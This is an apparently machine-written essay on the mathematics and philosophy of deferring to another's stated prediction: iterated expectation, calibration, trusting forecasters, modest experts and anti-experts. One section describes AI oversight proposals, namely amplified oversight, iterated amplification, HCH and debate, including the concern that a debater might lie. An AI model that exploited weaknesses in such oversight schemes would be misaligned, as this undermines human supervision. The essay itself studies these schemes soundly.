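# When an agent should defer to another's stated prediction: iterated expectation and trust in amplified oversight

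## Stated predictions, conditioning and the law of iterated expectations

Deference means adopting another's estimate as your own. People defer to weather services about rain and to surveyors about the state of a house, usually because they think the adviser knows more than they do. Probability theory gives an exact account of when this is reasonable, centred on the law of iterated expectations. When to defer matters for AI safety because some advisers are now AI systems, or teams of people and AI systems, whose full reasoning no single person can check.

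Suppose a company is deciding whether to carry out a complicated plan. Its overseer, a human reviewer who works with several AI assistants, reports that the plan has a 70% chance of success. Before the report, you would have said 50%. If the overseer started from the same assumptions as you and knows everything you know and more, you should change your estimate to 70%. The proof is short, but real overseers satisfy its premises only in part, so it helps to see exactly where the proof uses each one.

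### Expectation, conditioning and information

An expectation is defined over a list of the ways the world might be ("worlds"), each with a probability. Three tosses of a fair coin give eight worlds, each with probability 1/8. A quantity X is anything that has a numerical value in every world, such as the number of heads. Your expectation of X, written E[X], is the average of X over all the worlds, weighted by their probabilities. For the number of heads, it is 1.5. If X is instead 1 when the plan succeeds and 0 when it fails, E[X] is the probability of success, so a stated 70% is an estimate of 0.7.

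Conditioning is the standard way to take in new information. You remove the worlds that the information rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. If you learn that the first toss came up heads, four worlds remain, each with probability 1/4, and X averages 2 across them. In symbols, E[X | first toss heads] = 2, where the bar means "given".

An information partition lets you describe what an adviser knows without having learned it yourself. It divides the worlds into non-overlapping cells that together cover every possibility. The adviser can tell which cell contains the actual world, but cannot tell apart the worlds inside it. An adviser A who has seen the first two tosses has a partition of four cells (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), each holding two worlds that differ only in the third toss. If you have seen nothing, your partition is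 a single cell containing all eight worlds. Every cell of A's lies inside a cell of yours, which is precisely what it means to say that A knows everything you know, and more.

A's expectation, written E_A[X], is the average of X within the cell A is in. This average differs from world to world, so you can be uncertain about it just as you are about X.

| First two tosses | Your probability | A's estimate of X |
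|---|---|---|
| Two tails | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 2.5 |

### The average form and the conditional form

People often run together two statements about such an adviser. The average form is

E[X] = E[E_A[X]]

and the conditional form is

E[X | E_A[X] = y] = y.

Under the average form, the law of iterated expectations, your present estimate equals your average forecast of A's. In the example, the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, average to 1.5, your original estimate. So you cannot coherently expect A to move your estimate in a known direction. If you were already confident that the overseer's figure would be above your 50%, you should have raised your own before hearing it.

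Under the conditional form, once you learn that A's estimate is 2.5, you set yours to 2.5. This is the form that applies to the overseer's 70%, and philosophers call the corresponding rule Reflection.

Both forms follow if A shares your prior (the probabilities you each began with) and has a finer partition than yours. Call A's cells K₁, K₂ and so on, write P(Kᵢ) for your probability that the actual world lies in Kᵢ, and write eᵢ for the estimate that A holds there. A began with your probabilities and conditioned on Kᵢ, so eᵢ is the same number you would reach if you learned Kᵢ yourself:

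eᵢ = E[X | Kᵢ].

The average form comes from multiplying each estimate eᵢ by P(Kᵢ), your probability of its cell. The product P(Kᵢ) × eᵢ is the part of E[X] that the worlds in Kᵢ contribute. Each world is in exactly one cell, so these products add up to E[X]. Their sum is also, by definition, your expectation of A's estimate.

For the conditional form, pick out only the cells where eᵢ = y. When you learn that A's estimate is y, you learn that the actual world lies in one of those cells, and nothing else. Your new estimate is therefore a weighted average of A's estimates across them:

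E[X | E_A[X] = y] = (sum of P(Kᵢ) × eᵢ) ÷ (sum of P(Kᵢ)), over the cells where eᵢ = y.

Every eᵢ in that average equals y, so the average equals y. For example, if A says "1.5", you are left with the cells heads-tails and tails-heads. You don't know which one A is in, but you don't need to know that to estimate X.

Less formally, A holds the opinion you would hold if you had watched the first two tosses, so deferring to A means deferring to a better-informed version of yourself.

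### Why the average form is not enough

The conditional form implies the average form, because if your estimate equals y whenever A's is y, then averaging over all values of y gives the law of iterated expectations. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, prove this implication for a broad class of forecasts, including forecasts of means, quantiles and probabilities. The average form can hold even when the conditional form fails badly, as the coin tosses show. Suppose four advisers each watch the first two tosses and then report a number by a different rule. The last column of the table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the report and the actual number of heads, so lower is better.

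| Adviser's rule | Report after two tails, one of each, two heads | Average form | Conditional form | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its expectation | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | holds | holds | 0.25 |
| Exaggerates | 0, 1.5, 3 | holds | fails | 0.375 |
| Reverses its findings | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | holds | fails | 2.25 |
| Always gives the same number | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | holds | holds | 0.75 |

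The reverser's reports average 1.5, as they should, but anyone who takes a report of 2.5 at face value will be wrong by two heads on average. A predictor can therefore pass the average test and still be systematically misleading whenever its reports are informative.

A forecaster need not be perverse to fail in this way. Gneiting and Resin discuss one who knows the true mean of an outcome but whose forecast is too high or too low by a fixed amount, each with probability one half. The errors cancel on average, but a high forecast is more likely to contain an upward error than a downward one, because very high true means are rare. In their set-up, the true mean follows a standard normal distribution, so if the error is 0.75 either way, a forecast of 2 should lead you to expect an outcome of about 1.3. They also show that if the forecast and its error are statistically independent, the average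 form implies the conditional one. The honest adviser in the table meets that condition, since its only source of error is the third toss.

The empirical counterpart of the conditional form is what forecasters call calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, over the occasions when the stated prediction is y, the outcome averages y. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, require a mean forecast to match the average outcome both overall and conditional on the forecast itself. A common test regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether the line has intercept zero and slope one. An evaluator can run this test with only a record of forecasts and outcomes, without knowing what the forecaster knew.

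An adviser can be calibrated without being well informed, like the one who always says 1.5. Deferring to that adviser neither helps nor hurts you. Dimitriadis and Puke express a forecaster's average error as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts tell high outcomes from low ones), plus the uncertainty that any forecaster faces. The error is 0.125 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.375 for the exaggerator in the table and 0 − 0 + 0.75 = 0.75 for the constant adviser. The exaggerator does better overall, and if you know its habit, you can do better still by believing 2.5 when it says 3.

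The same split appears in real data. Dimitriadis and Puke compared two standard models that forecast the daily variance of returns on a stock-index future between 2008 and the start of 2022. The calibration test rejected the model that used detailed intraday trading data (p = 0.001) but not the one that used less information (p = 0.991). Yet the rejected model had the better average score (1.775 against 2.522, where lower is better), so an evaluator who kept only the model that passed the test would have discarded the better-informed one.

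### When you learn something else as well

So far you have learned A's estimate and nothing more. In practice you usually know other things too, or learn them later, and the rule has to survive their arrival. Write I for the extra information. The question is whether

E[X | E_A[X] = y and I] = y.

Suppose you know that A has seen two of the three tosses, but not which two, and A says "2.5". If you then learn that A saw the first two, your estimate stays at 2.5. It also stays at 2.5 if a friend who watched only the first toss tells you it was heads. Without A's report, that news would have raised your estimate from 1.5 to 2, but A saw that toss too and has already allowed for it.

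Then you learn that the third toss, which A has not seen, came up tails. There were 2 heads in total, so your estimate drops from 2.5 to 2, and it would be a mistake to keep A's. If the toss had come up heads, your estimate would have risen to 3. These two possible revised estimates average 2.5, so A's estimate was the right one to hold until you learned the result.

Deferring to A's estimate is still right when you have extra information if A also has that information, or if it is irrelevant once you know A's estimate. Otherwise, deference can fail. Information that A has rules out some of A's cells entirely and leaves the others whole, so the earlier argument still applies to the cells that remain. The result of a fourth coin tossed in another building is irrelevant information, since A doesn't know it but it has no bearing on X. Dimitriadis and Puke make the same point by defining calibration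 relative to a stated body of information, so a forecast can be calibrated relative to its own values but badly wrong relative to something the forecaster never saw.

So you may need to know what A knows, even when you cannot reconstruct A's reasoning. Suppose A saw two of the three tosses, picked at random, and says "1.5". You then learn that the third toss was tails. You should move to 1 if A had not seen that toss, and stay at 1.5 if A had. Since you don't know which, your estimate should be 4/3. The same difficulty arises with the company's overseer. If you heard this morning that a key supplier has gone bankrupt, you can't tell from the 70% alone whether it already reflects the news.

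The way a report reaches you can carry information that A lacks. Suppose a messenger has seen all three tosses and passes on A's "2.5" only when the third toss was tails. You should then expect 2 heads, even though A is honest and well informed and the message is accurate. A manager who consults ten overseers and forwards the most optimistic report creates a milder version of this problem, because the chosen overseer did not take into account how their report compared with the other nine.

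### What the proofs assume

Five assumptions carry the argument, and each of them can break.

- You and A share a prior. If A wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, it will report 2.8 after two heads. You can still work out what it saw, but your own estimate should be 2.5. (If A believes this because it has tested the coin, the difference is one of information, and you should listen.)
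- Information is nested: A knows everything that you know. The tails on the third toss broke this assumption.
- Computation is unlimited. In the partition picture, both of you have already drawn every consequence of what you know. Neither can be unsure about a remote digit of pi, since it is the same in every world. The picture therefore has no room for an adviser who is better informed only because it has thought for longer, and that is often the whole reason for consulting an AI system.
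- A is certain of its own beliefs. A's estimate is constant within each of its cells, so A can never wonder what its own estimate is. The proof of the conditional form relied on this when it treated "A's estimate is y" as a collection of whole cells. Philosophers call an adviser who is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to trust a modest expert, and for such an adviser the rule needs repair.
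- A reports honestly. The proof conditions on what A's estimate is, while all you observe is what A states. A known distortion does little harm, because you can undo it. An unknown one leaves you unable to say which cells the report has singled out.

### Overseers built from people and AI systems

These problems are most acute for the advisers that AI safety researchers have proposed for supervising systems more capable than any human supervisor.

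Amplified oversight is supervision in which AI help strengthens human judgment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines its goal as human feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as if the human understood all the reasons the system produced it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. These two conditions closely resemble nested information and unlimited computation. The paper gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which a lawyer could not check in a reasonable time. A second AI system trained to find flaws could point to a few suspect lines, which the lawyer could judge quickly.

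*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training AI models on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or evaluate. A human splits a question into sub-questions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model is then trained to predict the answers produced this way. At first the model is useless and the human answers alone. Once the model can handle easy questions, the human can use it to answer slightly harder ones, the model learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding distances in a network of 64 points, using a hand-written program in place of the human. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that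 this leaves open whether people can break up real problems in the same way.

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealisation of where that process might lead. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each sub-question exactly as the same person would if they too had the machine. The consultations form a tree, and if everyone asks ten sub-questions, the fifth level down contains 100,000 copies of the person. Nobody could build HCH, but it defines what someone's judgment would be with almost unlimited help of this kind. A central question in alignment theory is whether such a system would be better informed than every simpler computation it might have to supervise.

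Debate sets two AI systems against each other in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced a version in which both systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing, and one side's win is the other's loss. A short debate can settle a question that rests on a huge amount of reasoning, because each side directs the judge to the one point where it thinks the other is wrong. Suppose one debater claims to know the number of primes below some very large number. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The opponent names the half where the count is false, and the first debater divides that half again, until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime. Irving and colleagues say that for debate to work outside arithmetic,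 lying must be harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim about people and tasks, and the experiments that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* surveys give it mixed support.

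## A weather forecaster: trust on one question and the effect of your own information

The adviser in the coin example shared your prior and knew everything you knew. Real forecasters seldom do both, but people still sensibly rely on them. The post *Local Trust* describes a forecaster called Alice whose judgment about rain you would prefer to your own, even though you disagree with one of her numbers.

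Alice only ever puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. Before hearing from her, you believe the following.

| Alice says | How often she says it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

These figures are your own probabilities. They may come from her past record, but the example works the same way if they don't.

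Let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. To find your prior estimate, weight each rate of rain by how often Alice gives that forecast:

E[X] = (1/15 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.7) + (2/5 × 0.25) + (1/5 × 0) = 0.4.

Now suppose you learn only that Alice says at least 75%. You gave that a probability of 1/15 + 1/3 = 0.4, and you gave a probability of 0.3 to her saying it and rain following. Your new estimate is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. If you learn instead that she says exactly 75%, your estimate is 0.7. In symbols,

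E[X | E_A[X] ≥ 0.75] = 0.75, but E[X | E_A[X] = 0.75] = 0.7.

Reflection fails because your estimate is lower than hers when she says 75%. Even the average form fails, since you expect her forecast to average about 41.7% and your own estimate is 40%. But a weaker rule holds, which is that whenever you learn her estimate is at least some threshold, yours is at least that threshold too, and likewise for "at most". Total Trust applies this rule to every quantity, while local trust applies it only to chosen ones, in this case rain.

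### Letting Alice decide

In this example, deferring to Alice means preferring that she make a decision for you. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $28 if it rains and costs you $72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72%. Before you hear Alice's forecast, you must choose whether to use her probability of rain or yours to decide whether to take the bet.

| Whose probability decides | When you take the bet | Expected gain | Mean squared error |
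|---|---|---|---|
| Your prior | Never | $0 | 0.2400 |
| Alice's | She says 75% or 100% | $1.20 | 0.1458 |
| Yours, after hearing hers | She says 100% | $1.87 | 0.1450 |

When Alice says 75%, the chance of rain is actually 70%, so the bet loses $2 on average (0.7 × $28 − 0.3 × $72). She takes it anyway because she is overconfident at that level. Averaged over all occasions, this costs 67 cents, less than the $1.87 she gains by taking the bet when she is certain of rain. So you would rather let her decide than rely on your prior. You would do even better to hear her forecast and then decide yourself, because you know to treat her 75% as 70%.

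Whatever the stakes, you would rather let Alice decide than rely on your prior. If a bet breaks even between 25% and 75%, she takes it exactly when she says 75% or more, and it then rains three times in four. When she turns it down, it rains only one time in six. With a higher break-even point, she takes the bet only when rain is certain, and with a lower one she refuses only when rain is impossible. Trust concerns thresholds because anyone deciding on a bet needs to know which side of the break-even point the probability lies on, and a slightly wrong probability is often enough to get that right.

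*Local Trust* explains that this kind of trust also amounts to expecting the adviser to be at least as accurate as you are, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. You can trust an adviser in this way and still think her numbers are far off. Suppose you think the chance of rain is 50%, and Alice will say either 60% or 40%. You will become certain of rain if she says 60% and certain of a dry day if she says 40%. You would gladly let her bet for you, even though you think she is very underconfident.

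Trust of this kind can be limited to one subject. You can use the National Weather Service's probabilities to decide whether to carry an umbrella and ignore any it might offer about the price of Nvidia shares in ten years. You can also trust Alice about rain but not about a closely related quantity, such as one that equals 1 if it rains *and* she has said 75%, and 0 otherwise. Alice knows what she said, so her estimate of this quantity is 0.75 when she has said 75% and 0 when she hasn't. If you learn that her estimate is at least 0.75, you know which forecast she gave, and your own estimate is only 0.7. If you trusted her on every such combination of rain and her own forecast, and she were certain of her own opinions, you would have to match her numbers exactly.

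### Information she lacks

In the Alice example, all your information is about Alice. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) considers a case where you also know something about the weather that the forecaster doesn't. In its example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%.

You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore it either. Elga's answer is that your probability should be the one she would have if she learned about the seeding. With I again standing for your extra information, your estimate, once you know her probabilities, should be

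E_A[X | I]

rather than E_A[X]. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that anyone has seeded the clouds, and that rain would be 60% likely if they had. Then nearly all of her 5% comes from worlds with no seeding, and you should ignore those worlds. Your probability should be 60%.

The effect of seeding depends on the conditions her instruments show, so you could not get this answer by adding a fixed amount to her forecast. If her instruments show almost no cloud, seeding may make hardly any difference, and her conditional probability might be 6%. That probability takes the instruments into account, so you don't need to have seen them. You can deal with the bankrupt supplier in the same way, by asking the overseer how likely the plan is to succeed given that the supplier has failed.

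Elga separates deferring to a forecaster's information from deferring to her judgment, though people usually do both at once. You defer to her information if you think she knows everything relevant that you know, and more. You defer to her judgment if you accept the way she forms opinions from the information she has. Elga calls her an expert for you if you defer to both, and a guru if you defer only to her judgment. In the seeding case she is a guru. A drunk forecaster may have excellent information but be unable to weigh it, so you shouldn't treat her as either.

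Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of expert. You defer to a database expert because they have more information than you, and to an analyst expert because they are good at judging how one fact bears on another. You can give an analyst your own facts and use the answer. If you distrust a database expert's analysis, you can instead try to work out from their report what facts they had. The adviser who wrongly thought that the coin favoured heads was useful in this way.

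Elga applies the same reasoning to your own future opinions, which were the original subject of Reflection. Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast today but expects to have forgotten it in a year. He should not lower his confidence now to match the doubts he will have then. The guru rule gives this result because his future self would be confident if given his present memories. The rule does not work for Bob, who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive safely, because he will lose judgment as well as information.

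Losing track of time can also make it a mistake to defer to your later self. Suppose you are 50% confident that a train will come, and certain that if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. You have no watch. After fifty-five minutes you will wonder whether the hour has already passed, so your confidence will have dropped to, say, 40%. You can foresee this drop, but it gives you no reason to be less confident now. Your confidence now should match what your later self would have if told that exactly fifty-five minutes had passed.

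### Two forecasters

Suppose you ask two forecasters, A and C, about X, the difference between tomorrow's temperature and the seasonal average. X is the sum of three independent influences, U, V and W, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. C has measured only U and A has measured only the sum U + V, so C's estimate of X is U and A's is U + V.

If C alone reports 2, you should expect 2. If A then reports 0.5, you should move to 0.5, because C's report now adds nothing. The only part of X that A doesn't know is W, and C knows nothing about W. An overseer whose reports left nothing for any computation it supervised to add in this way would have what alignment theorists call dominance.

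The answer changes when you don't know who is better informed. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, has a fair coin decide which forecaster learns the single component and which learns the sum of two. You know about the coin but don't see how it lands. Each forecaster still deserves exact deference when you hear from only one of them, because each reports the right estimate for whatever they measured. When both report, their numbers are also evidence about who measured what. An estimate based on two components varies more than an estimate based on one, so the forecaster further from zero is probably the better informed. If A reports a and C reports c, the probability that A is the better informed is

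1 ÷ (1 + exp((c² − a²)/2)).

With reports of 2 from A and 0.5 from C, this comes to 87%. Your estimate is about 0.87 × 2 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 1.8, much closer to A's report than to the midpoint of 1.25. Weatherson works with the probability that the total is positive, and the pattern is the same. If one forecaster says 90% and the other says 75%, you should say about 88%.

This tilt towards the more opinionated forecaster depends on both of them being well calibrated. You would have no reason to favour an extreme report from someone who might be exaggerating.

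Many people would find it more natural to settle on fixed weights in advance, perhaps half each, and average the two forecasts. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved that this policy is incoherent if you also defer to each forecaster individually. No set of probabilities can meet all four of these conditions:

- You are not certain that A and C will give the same forecast.
- If you learn only that A's forecast is a, your probability is a.
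- If you learn only that C's forecast is c, your probability is c.
- If you learn both, your probability is ka + (1 − k)c, where k is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

The proof needs little more than the law of iterated expectations. Suppose you have heard A's forecast, a, and not yet C's. Your probability is a. It must also equal your average forecast of the probability you will hold once you have heard C, so

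a = ka + (1 − k)E[c | a].

It follows that E[c | a] = a. Whatever A says, you expect C to say the same on average. By the same argument, E[a | c] = c.

Two forecasts that may differ cannot each predict the other in this way. Averaging the product of the forecasts over the values of a gives E[ac] = E[a²], and averaging it over the values of c gives E[ac] = E[c²]. The expected squared gap between them is therefore

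E[(a − c)²] = E[a²] − 2E[ac] + E[c²] = 0.

A squared gap averages zero only if it is certain to be zero, which contradicts the first condition. So unless a company with two overseers is sure that they will agree, it can't have a policy of believing whichever one reports and taking the midpoint if both do.

Weatherson's example escapes the result because the weights shift with the forecasts, but it also requires infinitely many possible forecasts. He reports a theorem by Snow Zhang for cases where the forecasts can take only finitely many values. If you defer to each forecaster individually and they may disagree, your probability can't always fall strictly between theirs when they do, however you vary the weights. In a finite version of Weatherson's example, some forecast would be available only to the better-informed forecaster, so giving it would reveal who was better informed. Zhang's theorem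 applies to forecasts in whole percentages, since there are only 101 of them, although rounding Weatherson's forecasts would break the conditions only slightly.

Gallow would give up the assumption that you must defer to each forecaster individually. In his example, a friend tells you that both forecasters gave the figure 1/3 this morning, but can't remember whether each figure was for rain or dry weather. So each forecaster's probability of rain is either 1/3 or 2/3. You might adopt their shared probability if they agree, and 1/2 if they differ. If you fill in the remaining probabilities in one coherent way, hearing only that A's probability of rain is 1/3 moves yours to 5/12, because C may disagree. Alternatively, you can rank A above C and always follow A. With Gallow's numbers for this approach, hearing C's forecast alone leaves you at 1/2, where you began.

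Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the theorem to a larger class of methods for combining forecasts. They also find it odd that, under the theorem's conditions, whether you can fully trust one expert depends on features of the other.

### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

An epistemic authority is someone better placed than you to know the truth. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to your own reasons once you hear from such an authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief replaces them, while Jennifer Lackey holds that you should weigh an expert's testimony along with your other evidence.

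Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and appeals to track records. Suppose an authority gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and you would get 70. If your mistakes are unrelated to the authority's, you should expect to disagree on 34 questions, with the authority right on 27 of them. If you always follow the authority, you make 10 mistakes. If you go with your own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you make 20. Giving the authority extra but not full weight leaves you with a worse record than always following it.

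The argument depends on the words "no better than chance". Suppose you overrule the authority only in the ten disagreements where you feel surest, and you are right in six of them. Then you make 8 mistakes, fewer than the authority does. A defender of replacement can answer that anyone who can pick out those cases is the better judge of them, so they were never within the authority's scope. This reply preserves the principle but limits it to questions where you have nothing to add.

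Alice is a better guide to rain than your prior for every possible bet, but you can still improve on her forecast when she says 75%. A defender of replacement might accept that, because you are correcting her using what you know about her, not your own evidence about the sky. The cloud-seeding case is harder to accommodate, because seeding is evidence about rain. You rely on her judgment of how much the seeding matters, but you have to supply the information about it yourself.

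The coin tosses support the same conclusion. Weighing the adviser's estimate together with your own evidence is generally correct, and replacing your estimate with the adviser's is correct when theirs already accounts for everything relevant that you know. That special case is common, though, and people who try to weigh their evidence often count it twice. If your barometer is falling and the weather service has already used the same pressure reading, you have no reason to go above its forecast.

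Critics of replacement also object that it demands blind trust. Imagine that a doctor who has always given you good advice tells you to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's view replaces your own reasons about the treatment, the critics argue, you have no basis for recognizing that the advice is mad. In Elga's similar case, he will be confident of snow if his forecaster is, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy.

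Zagzebski replies that you can be surer that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is an authority, in which case you should stop treating the doctor as one. Suppose, for example, that you think there is one chance in a thousand that the doctor is badly confused today, that a confused doctor would give advice this absurd one time in a thousand, and that a competent doctor would give it one time in a billion. Once you hear the advice, confusion is about a thousand times likelier than competence. Ordinary surprising advice is much weaker evidence of confusion, because competent doctors often say things that surprise their patients. So the reply does not justify demoting an adviser every time you disagree.

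The reply works, but accepting it means accepting much of Lackey's view. You no longer use your own knowledge about pills to settle the dose directly, but you still use it to help decide whether you should listen to the doctor. Elga adds that you should not trust even a perfect adviser absolutely, because you should have some doubt about your ability to recognise one.

Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, examines how English law treats expert witnesses. He argues that only a weaker conception of authority than Zagzebski's suits the law, or any other setting where people must be able to justify their reliance on experts publicly.

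All of these positions assume that you can tell who the authorities are. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated agents who start without that knowledge. The agents use a large set of real human probability judgments and gradually give more weight to peers who outperform them. The simulated communities learned to defer to the better performers even when each agent relied only on its own experience, and they learned faster when agents shared reputations. Learning this way requires outcomes to compare the judgments with, which weather forecasters get every day.

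## An expert who doubts its own expertise

In Douven and Kriegeskorte's simulations, the agents who judged best did not necessarily know how good they were. Similarly, the best-informed person in a meeting often doesn't know that they are. The coin-toss proof of Reflection excluded such modest experts by assuming that the adviser was certain of its own beliefs. Without that assumption, learning everything about an expert's opinions can make it wrong to adopt them.

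### The unmarked clock

*The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga, 2013) discusses a clock with no marks on its face. Its minute hand moves in one-minute jumps, and a viewer across the room can't tell neighbouring positions apart. If the hand is at 17, her evidence supports a probability of 1/3 for each of 16, 17 and 18. If it is at 18, her evidence supports 1/3 for each of 17, 18 and 19, and so on around the dial.

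Suppose you know all this but haven't seen the clock, and you treat the opinions her evidence supports as your expert. You then learn that these opinions give probability 1/3 to each of 16, 17 and 18. Her evidence supports those opinions only if the hand is at 17, so you can be certain that it is there. Under Reflection, however, you would adopt the expert's opinions and give 17 a probability of 1/3.

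The viewer can't repeat your reasoning. She may know what opinions she holds, but not whether her evidence supports them. For all she can tell, the hand is at 16, in which case the right opinions would give a probability of 1/3 each to 15, 16 and 17. When you learned which opinions were right, you gained information that those opinions don't reflect.

McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal reasoners make only random errors, not systematic ones, and that the puzzle ignores this. To see why this might matter, suppose a hand at 17 gives the viewer an impression of 16, 17 or 18, each with probability 1/3. She knows which impression she has, so she knows which opinions it supports. If you learn those opinions, you learn nothing she doesn't already know, so Reflection holds. The puzzle arises only if the hand's actual position,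 rather than an impression she can identify, determines what her evidence supports.

Some reasons to expect modesty don't depend on clocks. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines that you and a colleague are judging which of two spoons is longer from the same evidence, and she is less confident than you are that it is the top one. If you were certain what the evidence supported, you would conclude that she had misread it and ignore her. Dorst thinks you should become less confident instead, which makes sense only if you weren't certain what the evidence supported. Some philosophers reply that you may ignore her if you did read the evidence correctly. But people who know they sometimes misread evidence can't usually tell when they have read it correctly.

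### Why Reflection fails for every modest expert

Suppose a project has one hidden fault, either in its software or in its hardware. Two reviewers, Ines and Tom, have examined the project. Ines is better informed if the fault is in the software, and Tom is better informed if it is in the hardware. Your adviser, A, is whichever of them is better informed, but you don't know who that is. Ines is 90% confident that the fault is in the software, so she is 90% confident that she is better informed than Tom.

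If you learn that A's opinions are exactly the ones Ines holds, you should be certain that A is Ines and that the fault is in the software. Ines is certain of neither, so you can't adopt her opinions.

The general proof has the same form. Let K be a complete description of A's opinions, with a probability for every proposition. Once you learn K, your probability for K is 1. But under Reflection you adopt all of A's opinions, including A's probability for K, which is less than 1 if A is modest. So you can follow Reflection on every question only if you are certain that the expert has no doubts about being the expert.

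Leaving out questions about the expert is not enough to avoid the problem. The location of the fault is an ordinary fact about the project, but Reflection still fails for it because the location is connected with who the expert is.

Philosophers first met this difficulty in rules for deferring to things other than people. In 1980 David Lewis proposed that if you know the objective chance of an event, your probability for the event should equal that chance. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection, a rule for deferring to your own future opinions. Lewis had already noticed that modest chances would cause a problem for his principle. On some theories chances are modest, because they depend on the whole pattern of events, including future ones.

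A simplified theory of this kind shows the problem. Suppose a coin is tossed only four times in the history of the universe, and its chance of landing heads is the proportion of heads among those four tosses. So far it has landed heads once and tails once. If the chance of heads is 1/2, the chance that the next two tosses both land heads is 1/4. But if they did, three of the four tosses would be heads, and the chance of heads would have been 3/4 all along. So once you know that the chance of heads is 1/2, your probability that the next two tosses both land heads should be 0, not 1/4.

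### New Reflection and the anti-expert

In 1994, Ned Hall and Lewis each published a repair, under which a person should adopt the probability that the chances assign to an event on the assumption that they are the true chances. In the example, the probability of two more heads, given that the chance of heads is 1/2, is correctly 0.

The corresponding rule for experts is New Reflection. On learning A's opinions in full, you adopt the opinions that A would hold if told that they were the expert's:

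E[X | K] = E_A[X | K].

This applies Elga's rule for gurus, with K in place of the news about cloud seeding. If Ines were told that she is the better-informed reviewer, she would be certain the fault was in the software. If the clock viewer were told which opinions her evidence supports, she would be certain the hand was at 17.

New Reflection is a sensible requirement, but it hardly restricts what the expert thinks before hearing the news. An expert who makes decisions for you will act on those earlier opinions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example with only two possible worlds. You give each world a probability of 0.5, and the expert gives the true one only 0.2.

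The two reviewers could easily end up in this position if each suspected the other's department. Ines might think there is an 80% chance that the fault is in the hardware, while Tom thinks there is an 80% chance it is in the software. Whichever of them is better informed, A gives the truth a probability of 0.2. A is therefore an anti-expert, but New Reflection still holds, because each reviewer would become certain of the truth on learning that they were the better informed.

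The average form of iterated expectation holds as well. Let X be 1 if the fault is in the software and 0 if it is in the hardware. A's estimate of X is 0.2 if the fault is in the software and 0.8 if it isn't, so your average forecast of A's estimate is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

the same as your own estimate. The same is true of every proposition that the two worlds can distinguish, and of every quantity.

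If you must bet $1 at even odds on whether the fault is in the hardware or the software, and A chooses for you, A always picks the wrong one and you lose. More generally, when a bet on the software has a break-even probability between 20% and 80%, A accepts it exactly when it will lose. Outside that range, A makes the same choice you would, wherever the fault is.

If you planned to adopt A's opinions, somebody could take your money without knowing where the fault was. Today they offer you a bet that wins $1.90 if the fault is in the software and loses $0.10 if it is in the hardware. You accept because you think the two are equally likely. Tomorrow, after you have adopted A's opinions, they offer a second bet that loses $2 if the fault is in the software and wins $2 if it is in the hardware. If the fault is in the software, you now think it is probably in the hardware, so you accept and lose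 $2. If the fault is in the hardware, you now think it is probably in the software, so you decline. Either way, you lose 10 cents overall. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can construct such a trap if and only if there is a decision you would rather not leave to the adviser.

### A modest expert worth trusting

In the earlier version, Ines is 90% confident that the fault is in the software. If Tom is now 80% confident that it is in the hardware, A gives the truth a probability of 0.9 in one world and 0.8 in the other. Dorst and colleagues use these numbers in another of their examples. The table compares the two versions of A with your own opinion.

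| Who decides | Probability given to the truth (software fault, hardware fault) | Average estimate of X | Result of the even-odds bet | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 on average | 0.25 |
| Modest expert | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.55 | Always wins $1 | 0.025 |
| Anti-expert | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 | Always loses $1 | 0.64 |

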